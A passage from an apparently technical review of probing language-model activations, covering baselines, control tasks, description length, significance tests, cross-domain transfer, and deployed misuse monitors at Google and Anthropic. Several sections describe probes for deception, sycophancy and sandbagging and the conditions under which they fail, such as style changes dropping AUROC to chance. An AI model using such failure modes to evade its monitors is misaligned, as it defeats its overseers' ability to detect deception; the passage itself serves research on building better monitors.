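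Whether probes beat text classifiers can depend on the label, even within one study. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) decoded which reasoning operation a passage performs. Probes beat the text classifiers overall in all three models, but not for breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made the comparison harder with 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong label. Probes classified the misleading aspect correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers using word sequences or sentence embeddings.

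A smaller language model can also serve as a text baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never had this problem, because the prompts that caused the problem were more ambiguous. The difference between the two accuracies is better evidence about the large model than the full 0.866, though the large model may represent the same ambiguity in more detail.

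The embedding-layer baseline shows whether a probe's accuracy depends on computation by the network. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, probed the small model Gemma 3 1B for positive and negative adjectives. Accuracy was 100% at the embedding layer, even on adjectives absent from training, because words with similar meanings already have similar embeddings. He then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy was now 50% at the embedding layer and rose to 100% by layer 8. Only this second result is evidence that the network computes something, although both probes reached 100%.

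This baseline fails without warning if the probe reads only the last token and every prompt ends with the same words. The embedding at that position is then identical for all prompts, so the probe can only perform at chance. Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt gives a fairer comparison.

An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat on some tasks than on others, and the difficulty also depends on which parts of the network are random. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of truth probe on layer 12. Their AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model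 and 95.7% on a version with random weights in every layer above the word embeddings. Most words have one usual part of speech, and the random layers preserved enough of each word's identity for a probe to predict that part of speech. For SAE latents, the corresponding baseline is an SAE with a random dictionary or encoder, as described earlier.

Shuffling the labels tests the decoding procedure more than the representation. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way label averaged 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels and 0.332 on shuffled ones, close to the one third expected by chance. Repeating the shuffle gives a p-value. *From Behavior to Mechanism* shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer, and from layer 16 onwards the real accuracy beat every shuffled run, so p is about 1/201. A single shuffle can mislead when the test set is small. With 48 test prompts, Leung reports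 a real accuracy of 1.0 at one layer and a gap of 0.73 between real and shuffled accuracy, so the shuffled accuracy was 0.27, well below chance.

A probe that relies on punctuation or prompt format will pass the permutation check, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the format as well as to the intended property.

### A perfect score for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a claim that passes the permutation check. They gave 250 questions from each of three datasets to the language model Qwen3-14B. LogiQA represented deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge represented inductive reasoning, and αNLI represented abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

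Each type of reasoning here has its own dataset, so a probe that recognises LogiQA's style would score just as well as one that recognises its type of reasoning. The datasets differ in vocabulary, subject and format. For example, αNLI questions have two possible answers, while the others have four. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped αNLI, the probe still separated the other two datasets almost perfectly, so the number of answers can't fully explain its accuracy.

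The paper's main test was to predict each activation from the source, the number of answers and the length of the response, subtract the prediction, and train a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The paper concludes that the original probe had detected only format.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Predicting activations from the source and subtracting the result removes almost exactly the mean of each class. A linear probe can't tell apart classes with equal means, according to the theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal. They leave a milder version, which removes only the number of answers and the response length, to future work.

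The 33.3% accuracy reported for a classifier given only the number of answers also looks like a mistake. Such a classifier should be able to reach 66.7% by identifying every αNLI question and assigning all the others to one of the remaining types.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested the model's behaviour in two ways. First, they compared its written reasoning with descriptions of the three types of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model uses a single strategy. However, if they scored all 750 answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the match is weak but unlikely to be an accident. Second, they tried to change the type of reasoning by shifting activations. This corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random shifts, but they tested at most 15 questions, too few to detect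 a moderate effect.

The study shows that the 100% score is not evidence that Qwen3-14B represents types of reasoning, because type and source cannot be separated in the data. The model may still represent types of reasoning. Finding out would require several types within one dataset, or several datasets for each type, with whole datasets held out for testing.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

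The same difficulty affects probes meant to detect a model's hidden intentions. Researchers often produce examples of bad behaviour by instructing the model to behave that way, and the instruction, or the model's written reasoning about it, then becomes part of the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

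Filtering can leave some of the evidence in place, because later tokens' activations may carry information from an instruction that the probe no longer reads directly. The study therefore also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. This comparison changes the model as well as the text, so some of the drop may come from the change of model. Still, 0.51 is practically chance, and a probe would be most useful for a sandbagging model that never mentions its plan.

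*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A probe that had only lost its signal would score 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked harmless requests above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so reversing its output would make it accurate again. Removing the words must have left or created a strong cue that points the other way. The probe therefore depended on vocabulary, but the activations may still contain other information about intent.

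A monitor may rely on any textual evidence that will also be present in deployment. Relying on textual evidence is a problem when the text in real use won't contain that evidence, or when the claim is about something hidden.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even with sound data, a powerful decoder may learn the task from its labels and use the activations only to identify the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a second task that has arbitrary labels.

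A control task for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. "Table" might be an adverb wherever it occurs, and "quickly" a pronoun. A probe can solve the task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Unlike freely permuted labels, these tags stay the same from training to test, so a probe that has memorised them can label any test word that also occurs in the training set. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

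| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary one, so its slight advantage on the real task is not evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most common way to regularise such probes, mostly failed to improve it.

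Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity rewards decoders for being bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on arbitrary labels can come only from the probe. Its method, which uses the language model as the probe, scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests indicated that the method learned little by itself. A representation that makes words easy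 to tell apart helps with any labelling of words, so the control score reflects both the representation and the probe.

Word-based controls don't suit a probe that reads one activation per text, but similar controls can test for other things the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable cue. The probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model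 and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

### How many bits the labels cost

Accuracy measures how well a decoder performs, but not how hard that performance was to achieve. Voita and Titov measure both with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Without a trained probe, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where *K* is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, where a label with predicted probability *p* costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain after each block. If block *i* ends at example $t_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights at that point, the total is

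$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j)$$

where *S* is the number of blocks. Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 cost 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 needs an average of 0.5 bits for each of the next 400 labels, and a probe trained on 500 needs 0.2 bits for each of the last 500, the total is 100 + 200 + 100 = 400 bits. With arbitrary labels that the probe learns more slowly, at 0.95 and then 0.6 bits, the total is 780. Both probes might be highly accurate after training on all 1,000.

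Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a neural network with two hidden layers. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: parts of speech | Accuracy: control | Length: parts of speech | Length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real ones, but the arbitrary labels take 1.7 times as many bits to describe. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. In the earlier comparison, the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%, and the description lengths were 192 and 294. A second version of the method, which includes the probe's weights directly in the description length, gave similar results.

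The table also shows that ELMo's second layer scores better on selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang found, but the first scores better on description length. The second layer is more selective mainly because arbitrary labels are harder to learn from it, which doesn't make parts of speech any easier to decode. Description length is the more direct measure of where a property is easiest to decode.

Description length is also useful for comparing joint and independent decoders. Early mistakes lengthen the description for a joint decoder that needs thousands of examples to learn the correlations, while later mistakes lengthen it for an independent decoder that levels off at a lower accuracy. The decoder with the shorter total did better over the whole range of training sizes. But a decoder that relies on a shortcut can also have a short description. The source of a reasoning question is very easy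 to learn, so Qwen3-14B's perfect probe would probably have a short description too.

### What the input already contains

Pimentel and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing can't add information. If a network gives every sentence a different set of activations, we could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations $R$ then contain exactly as much information about a label $T$ as the sentence $S$:

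$$I(T;R)=I(T;S)$$

Any network that keeps its inputs distinct, trained or not, preserves all the information that its input sentences carry about a label. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how well the sentences predict the label, and nothing about the network.

A real probe gives a lower bound on this information, and the bound gets tighter as the probe's predictions improve. To estimate the information, we should therefore use the best probe available, however complicated. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between reading a property from the activations and learning the task. Their advice to use the best probe is the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's because the two papers use probes to measure different things.

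They compare the estimate with what a probe can learn from the word alone, without its sentence, and call the difference the gain. For parts of speech in English, the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. The gain of 0.16 bits is 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so the probe had not learned to use everything in BERT's activations.

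For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easily a decoder can extract information, though they say this ease is hard to define. Description length is one attempt to define it, by counting the examples or weights that a decoder needs.

Subtracting a baseline's score from a decoder's can hide a real contribution from the activations. Suppose the kind of decoder we use can predict a binary label from the words for half of the texts, and from the activations for only the other half. A decoder given the words is 75% accurate if it guesses on the rest, and so is one given the activations. The difference is zero, yet a decoder given both would be 100% accurate. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore compares a decoder given the baseline input and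 the activations with one given the baseline input and a vector of zeros. Any improvement must come from something in the activations that this kind of decoder couldn't extract from the baseline input.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) plays down the dispute, arguing that changing the labels and changing the representation are equivalent controls if the change is random. In practice, the measures still support different claims. High selectivity suggests that the probe did not merely memorise words, a short description length suggests that the property is easy to learn from the activations, and a conditional gain suggests that the activations help predict the property beyond what a named baseline provides.

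### Is a one-point gain real?

Suppose an independent decoder has passed all these checks and is right on 87% of 1,700 test examples. The standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times0.13}{1700}}=0.0082,$$

so the 95% interval is about ±1.6 points. If a joint decoder reaches 88%, its interval shares about two thirds of its length with the independent decoder's. The polynomial probes in the previous section were tested on about 1,700 prompts, and their gains over linear probes were mostly of this size.

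Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because both decoders answered the same questions. Most examples are easy or hard for both and say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the examples that one decoder gets right and the other gets wrong. If the joint decoder alone is right on *b* examples and the independent decoder alone on *c*,

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A one-point gain on 1,700 examples means *b* − *c* = 17.

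| Only joint right | Only independent right | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 22 | 2.18 | 0.03 |
| 117 | 100 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but it is significant only when the decoders rarely disagree. With 17 extra correct answers, that means disagreeing on at most 75 test examples. Readers can't check significance if a paper reports the two accuracies but not the number of disagreements. For F1 or AUROC, we can resample the test examples with replacement a few thousand times and calculate the difference between the decoders each time.

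These calculations assume independent examples. If the 1,700 examples are tokens from 17 texts, 100 from each, and errors within a text have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to 1,700/(1 + 99 × 0.1) = 156 independent examples, and the interval grows from ±1.6 to ±5.3 points. Resampling whole texts rather than individual tokens accounts for this correlation. Scores from five cross-validation folds aren't independent either, because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their examples.

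A paired test compares two particular trained decoders, and another training run might reverse the result. In Voita and Titov's experiments, decoding from ELMo's first layer was more accurate than decoding from its second with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). If five runs gave joint-decoding gains of 1.4, 0.3, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.9 points, the mean would be 0.7, but the 95% interval would run from −0.1 to 1.5, so those runs would not establish a gain. The loss for logistic regression has a single minimum, so changing the seed may not change the result, and it is better to draw a new training sample for each run.

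### A checklist for published claims

1. Did the authors keep texts with the same source document, template or question on one side of the split?
2. Did they choose units, layer and penalty without the test set?
3. Does the label vary within each source? If not, the probe may have learned the source.
4. How far does the probe beat the best text-only classifier, trained on the same labels?
5. What does the same probe score on the embedding layer and on an untrained network?
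6. If the decoder is non-linear, how does it do on a control task?
7. For a hidden behaviour, does the score survive when nothing in the text reveals it?
8. Is the gain over the simpler decoder larger than the variation between runs, and did a paired test confirm it?

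## Keeping a decoder accurate on new data and in deployed monitors

Held-out examples from the training source can't show which cue a probe relies on if several cues always occur together in that source. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks whether a statement is false, and another tracks whether it goes against what the user expects. In ordinary lists of true and false facts, the two signals rise and fall together, and a probe that weights them equally detects false statements almost perfectly. If the user has asked for falsehoods, one signal rises when the other falls, so they cancel out and the probe's AUROC drops to 0.5. If the probe gives more weight to the signal for user expectations, its AUROC falls below 0.5.

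A probe can also fail because the correlations it relied on have changed, as in the earlier two-unit example, or because all its scores have shifted. If every score rises by the same amount on new data, AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold produces more false alarms.

### Train on one domain, test on the others

The standard test is to train a probe on each domain, test it on every domain, and arrange the results in a matrix with one row per training domain and one column per test domain. The diagonal contains the ordinary held-out scores. It's best to compare each off-diagonal score with the diagonal score in its column, which shows how well a linear probe can do on that domain when trained on data from it.

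*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* runs this test on Llama-3.3-70B with ten datasets. Five contain true and false claims of different types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), and three come from earlier research on models that lie to achieve a goal. In the sycophancy dataset, the model answers a science question, then answers it again after a user with impressive credentials proposes an answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as lying. In the last, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies because they violate the user's expectation.

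Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five types of claim also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophancy and on the inverted dataset. The probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary claims. It's debatable whether this last result is a fault, because a probe that detected only literal falsehood would rank the inverted examples exactly backwards. The low score on sycophancy is more worrying for anyone who wants a general lie detector.

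A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, so one direction can work across these domains, although training on only one doesn't find it. Each domain also has narrower directions of its own. After the researchers removed the directions that several domains shared, they could still train an accurate probe for each domain, but it was close to chance on the others. Poor transfer between two probes is therefore weak evidence that a model has two separate concepts of truth. The joint probe's success doesn't show that it would detect a kind of lie absent from its training data, and the researchers warn that it may not.

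Further training of the model can change the matrix. Probes trained on four of the types of claim had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, a similar change appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty. It still seems sensible to repeat the test whenever a developer updates the model.

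### The covariance-weighted cosine

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. In the truthfulness study, this was near zero for most pairs of domains, even pairs whose probes transferred almost perfectly. The study therefore uses a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,u}\;\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,v}}$$

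Here $u$ is the probe we want to test, $v$ is a probe trained on the new domain, and $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the new activations, with both classes together. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. For example, if one probe reads only the first of two units and the other reads only the second, their ordinary cosine is 0. If the units have a correlation of 0.8, the weighted cosine is also 0.8, so the probes will usually rank examples in a similar order.

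Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to other layers, two smaller models, gender classification and general language tasks. In all eight conditions, R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine, while it ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine.

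They explain the straight line through the probe's signal-to-noise ratio (d-prime, or $d'$) on the new data. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. If the new classes are equal in size and a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly, the weighted cosine is close to $d'/\sqrt{4+d'^2}$. Both rise steeply and then flatten as $d'$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

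| d-prime on new data | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The derivation also predicts when the linear relationship weakens. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used difference in means for the probes, and to 0.83 when they used the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance. In simulations, it fell to 0.67 when the classes overlapped heavily and to 0.84 when some tasks had very unbalanced classes.

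The fit is less surprising than it looks, because Ying and colleagues measured the weighted cosine on the same examples they used to train the reference probes. Each reference probe had 8,192 units to fit and at most about 2,000 training examples, so it could reproduce its training labels almost exactly. The weighted cosine is therefore close to the correlation between the tested probe's scores and those labels. That correlation itself measures accuracy, and calculating it requires labelled data from the new domain, which could be used to measure AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for correcting arguments based on the angle between probes, since two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still make the same predictions.

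Whether two probes agree on new data also depends heavily on how the units are correlated in that data. When Ying and colleagues kept each unit's variance but set the correlations to zero, R² fell from 0.980 to 0.438, no better than the 0.441 they found for the ordinary cosine. On general language tasks, it fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

Even so, a joint decoder won't necessarily transfer better. LDA transferred worst in the earlier comparison of truth probes, but the truthfulness study chose logistic regression over both LDA and difference in means because it transferred better between types of claim.

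### Deception probes under pressure

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on true and false factual claims and used it to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites their AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B as an example of benchmark results that look almost perfect. The truthfulness study found that both its own probes and those from earlier work failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

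Kumar tested deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. He used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers: factual questions with instructions to answer truthfully or falsely, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. Before collecting data, he wrote down what four hypotheses predicted.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Verdict |
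|---|---|---|
| Deception is a single direction | Probes transfer with an AUROC of at least 0.90 | Rejected |
| Deception occupies several dimensions | Several components decode better than one | Weakly supported |
| Deception forms a one-sided cone | Variation is asymmetric | Inconclusive |
| Probes detect uncertainty about the next word | Removing uncertainty lowers AUROC by more than 0.10 | Rejected |

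The fourth conclusion is the best supported, because removing the effect of uncertainty did not lower AUROC by more than 0.004 in any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Within a dataset, one direction is enough to detect deception. The full logistic regression uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The first principal component did worse, perhaps because the direction of largest variance has little to do with deception. On the factual questions, its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80, while five components together gave at least 0.91.

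The transfer matrix is better evidence. For the largest model, it was:

| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Training on one dataset doesn't produce a general deception probe. Kumar also concludes that no universal probe is possible, but he doesn't report training a probe on all three datasets, the approach that restored performance in the truthfulness study.

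His search for a subspace probably couldn't have succeeded. He compared the variation in honest-minus-deceptive differences with the variation after randomly reversing their signs. Reversing a vector doesn't change its contribution to the total squared variation, so the randomised data would show at least about as much variation as the real data. His finding that no component was significant is therefore little evidence for or against such a subspace.

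It is also unclear what the probes detect. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions, the model had ignored the instruction to deceive and answered correctly. The probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000 whether or not the model had lied, so they seem to detect the instruction itself, or perhaps an intention to follow it. This is the problem of textual evidence discussed in the previous section.

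Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate speech or formal prose. The 27-billion-parameter model's probe fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. When he added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the probe scored 0.983 on the other four. He attributes the failure to narrow training data, but the two experiments used different layers. At the new layer, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.921 on the same four test styles, so most of the recovery came from the change of layer, and the added styles contributed 0.062. Probes at both layers were nearly perfect on ordinary answers, which suggests choosing the layer with validation data that include a change of style or domain.

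Other changes of context can reverse a probe's predictions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), an existing probe on Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.982 when the model wrote its own answers in a persona, but 0.201 when the researchers supplied the answers. The paper's own probe stayed at 0.900 or above in both conditions on three models, so such failures aren't inevitable. All of this evidence comes from situations that researchers set up, and a model that deceived without being told to might look different.

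### From synthetic data to real conversations

Developers who want to monitor a deployed model face the same shift, because they have few examples of the behaviour they want to catch. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes only on synthetic prompts, then tested them on six outside datasets, including medical conversations, tool use and attempts to elicit harmful answers. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Their average AUROC was comparable to that of separate language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used about a millionth of the computation, not counting the computation needed to produce the activations.

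At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes, and with more examples the probes overtook the best prompted monitor. The synthetic data still helped when 256 target examples were available.

These tests are probably easier than real traffic. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, although manual checks mostly agreed with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded ambiguous conversations and balanced each test set so that half its conversations were high-stakes.

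### One harmful request in 10,000

A monitor's false-alarm rate matters much more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or 0.9%. In general, if π is the share of harmful requests, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

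$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

AUROC doesn't depend on π, so the same probe would have the same AUROC on a balanced test set, where 99% of its alarms would be right.

Raising the threshold helps if the probe still catches enough harmful requests. With 90% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 47% of alarms would be right. Most probes detect far fewer harmful requests well before the false-alarm rate gets that low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects when AI agents falsify information. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 57% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 19% at a rate of 1%. Those rates are per conversation turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, a harmless 20-turn run would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm even at the 1% rate.

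Estimating very low false-alarm rates takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, we would need about 30,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. Unlabelled traffic can supply them if nearly all requests are harmless, because the share the probe flags is then close to its false-alarm rate. Measuring how many harmful requests the probe misses still requires labelled harmful examples.

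The threshold should also reflect how harmful each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The last kind of false alarm does less harm overall because such questions are a small part of normal use.

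### Adding a second check

In a cascade, a slower, more accurate classifier examines only the requests that the probe flags. In the example above, suppose this second classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 81 of the 90 harmful requests and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so 45% of the final alarms would be right. The second classifier would examine only 1% of the traffic, but the share of harmful requests detected would fall from 90% to 81%.

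This calculation is optimistic because the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like harmful requests. The second classifier will probably do worse on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, only 7% of the final alarms would be correct.

A false alarm from the first stage uses some computation but doesn't affect the user, so the probe's threshold can be much lower than it would be for a probe working alone. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes detected far more at false-alarm rates of 20–40%, which would be unacceptable without a second check.

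They sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the probe's and the language model's scores. This did better than either method alone for a given amount of computation, even with some language models that were weaker than the probe. However, selecting conversations near the median depends on their balanced test sets, where the median falls between the two classes. In real traffic, the median request would be clearly harmless, so a monitor should instead select conversations with scores near the probe's decision threshold.

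### Probes for Gemini

The Gemini study tested probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but real prompts can contain up to a million tokens. The table shows some of the results on long prompts and the weighted error over all nine test sets.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
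|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention with rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. If a harmful request takes up 50 of 900,000 tokens and each of those tokens scores 10 points above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.0006. The MultiMax probe avoids this by taking the maximum over tokens for each of several heads, but a longer harmless prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score. The rolling-window version reduces this problem by computing an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average.

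Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found ideas similar to MultiMax and reached a weighted error of 2.53%. The choice of design mattered much more than training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best.

In the study's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly outperform the best probe, although the text states at one point that the probe outperforms all the language-model classifiers. The stronger argument for probes is their cost, which was less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. In the cascade, a very low or very high probe score determines the classification, and requests with scores in between go to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has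 since used these findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

The study covers only one kind of misuse and only the user's input. Like other classifiers, probes are also vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic has built a similar system for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with a cascade of two language models that processed the user's messages and the model's answer together. The smaller one passed only about 10% of the traffic to the larger one, but it still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it had to check all the traffic.

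They replaced the first stage with a linear probe, and in the second they combined a probe with a language-model classifier. The combination did better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens and gave more weight to the tokens most relevant to the label. The weighting matters because the label applies to the whole exchange, while the probe has to score an answer as the model writes it, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly.

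The new system used an eighth as much compute as the cascade without probes. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic without acting on its decisions, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system flags five exchanges in 10,000. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most one flag in five could be correct. The real share of harmful exchanges isn't known, and if it is much lower, nearly all the flags are false alarms.

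## Testing whether the network uses what was decoded

An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the decoded information. Suppose the second of a layer's two units records sentence length, but every outgoing weight from that unit is zero. A probe can decode length perfectly, yet changing the unit's value would have no effect on the network's output. Similarly, a transformer's residual stream can easily carry information that no later layer uses.

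Researchers test whether a network uses the decoded information by removing it, shifting activations along a direction, or swapping in activations from another input, and then measuring the effect on the output.

### Removing the information

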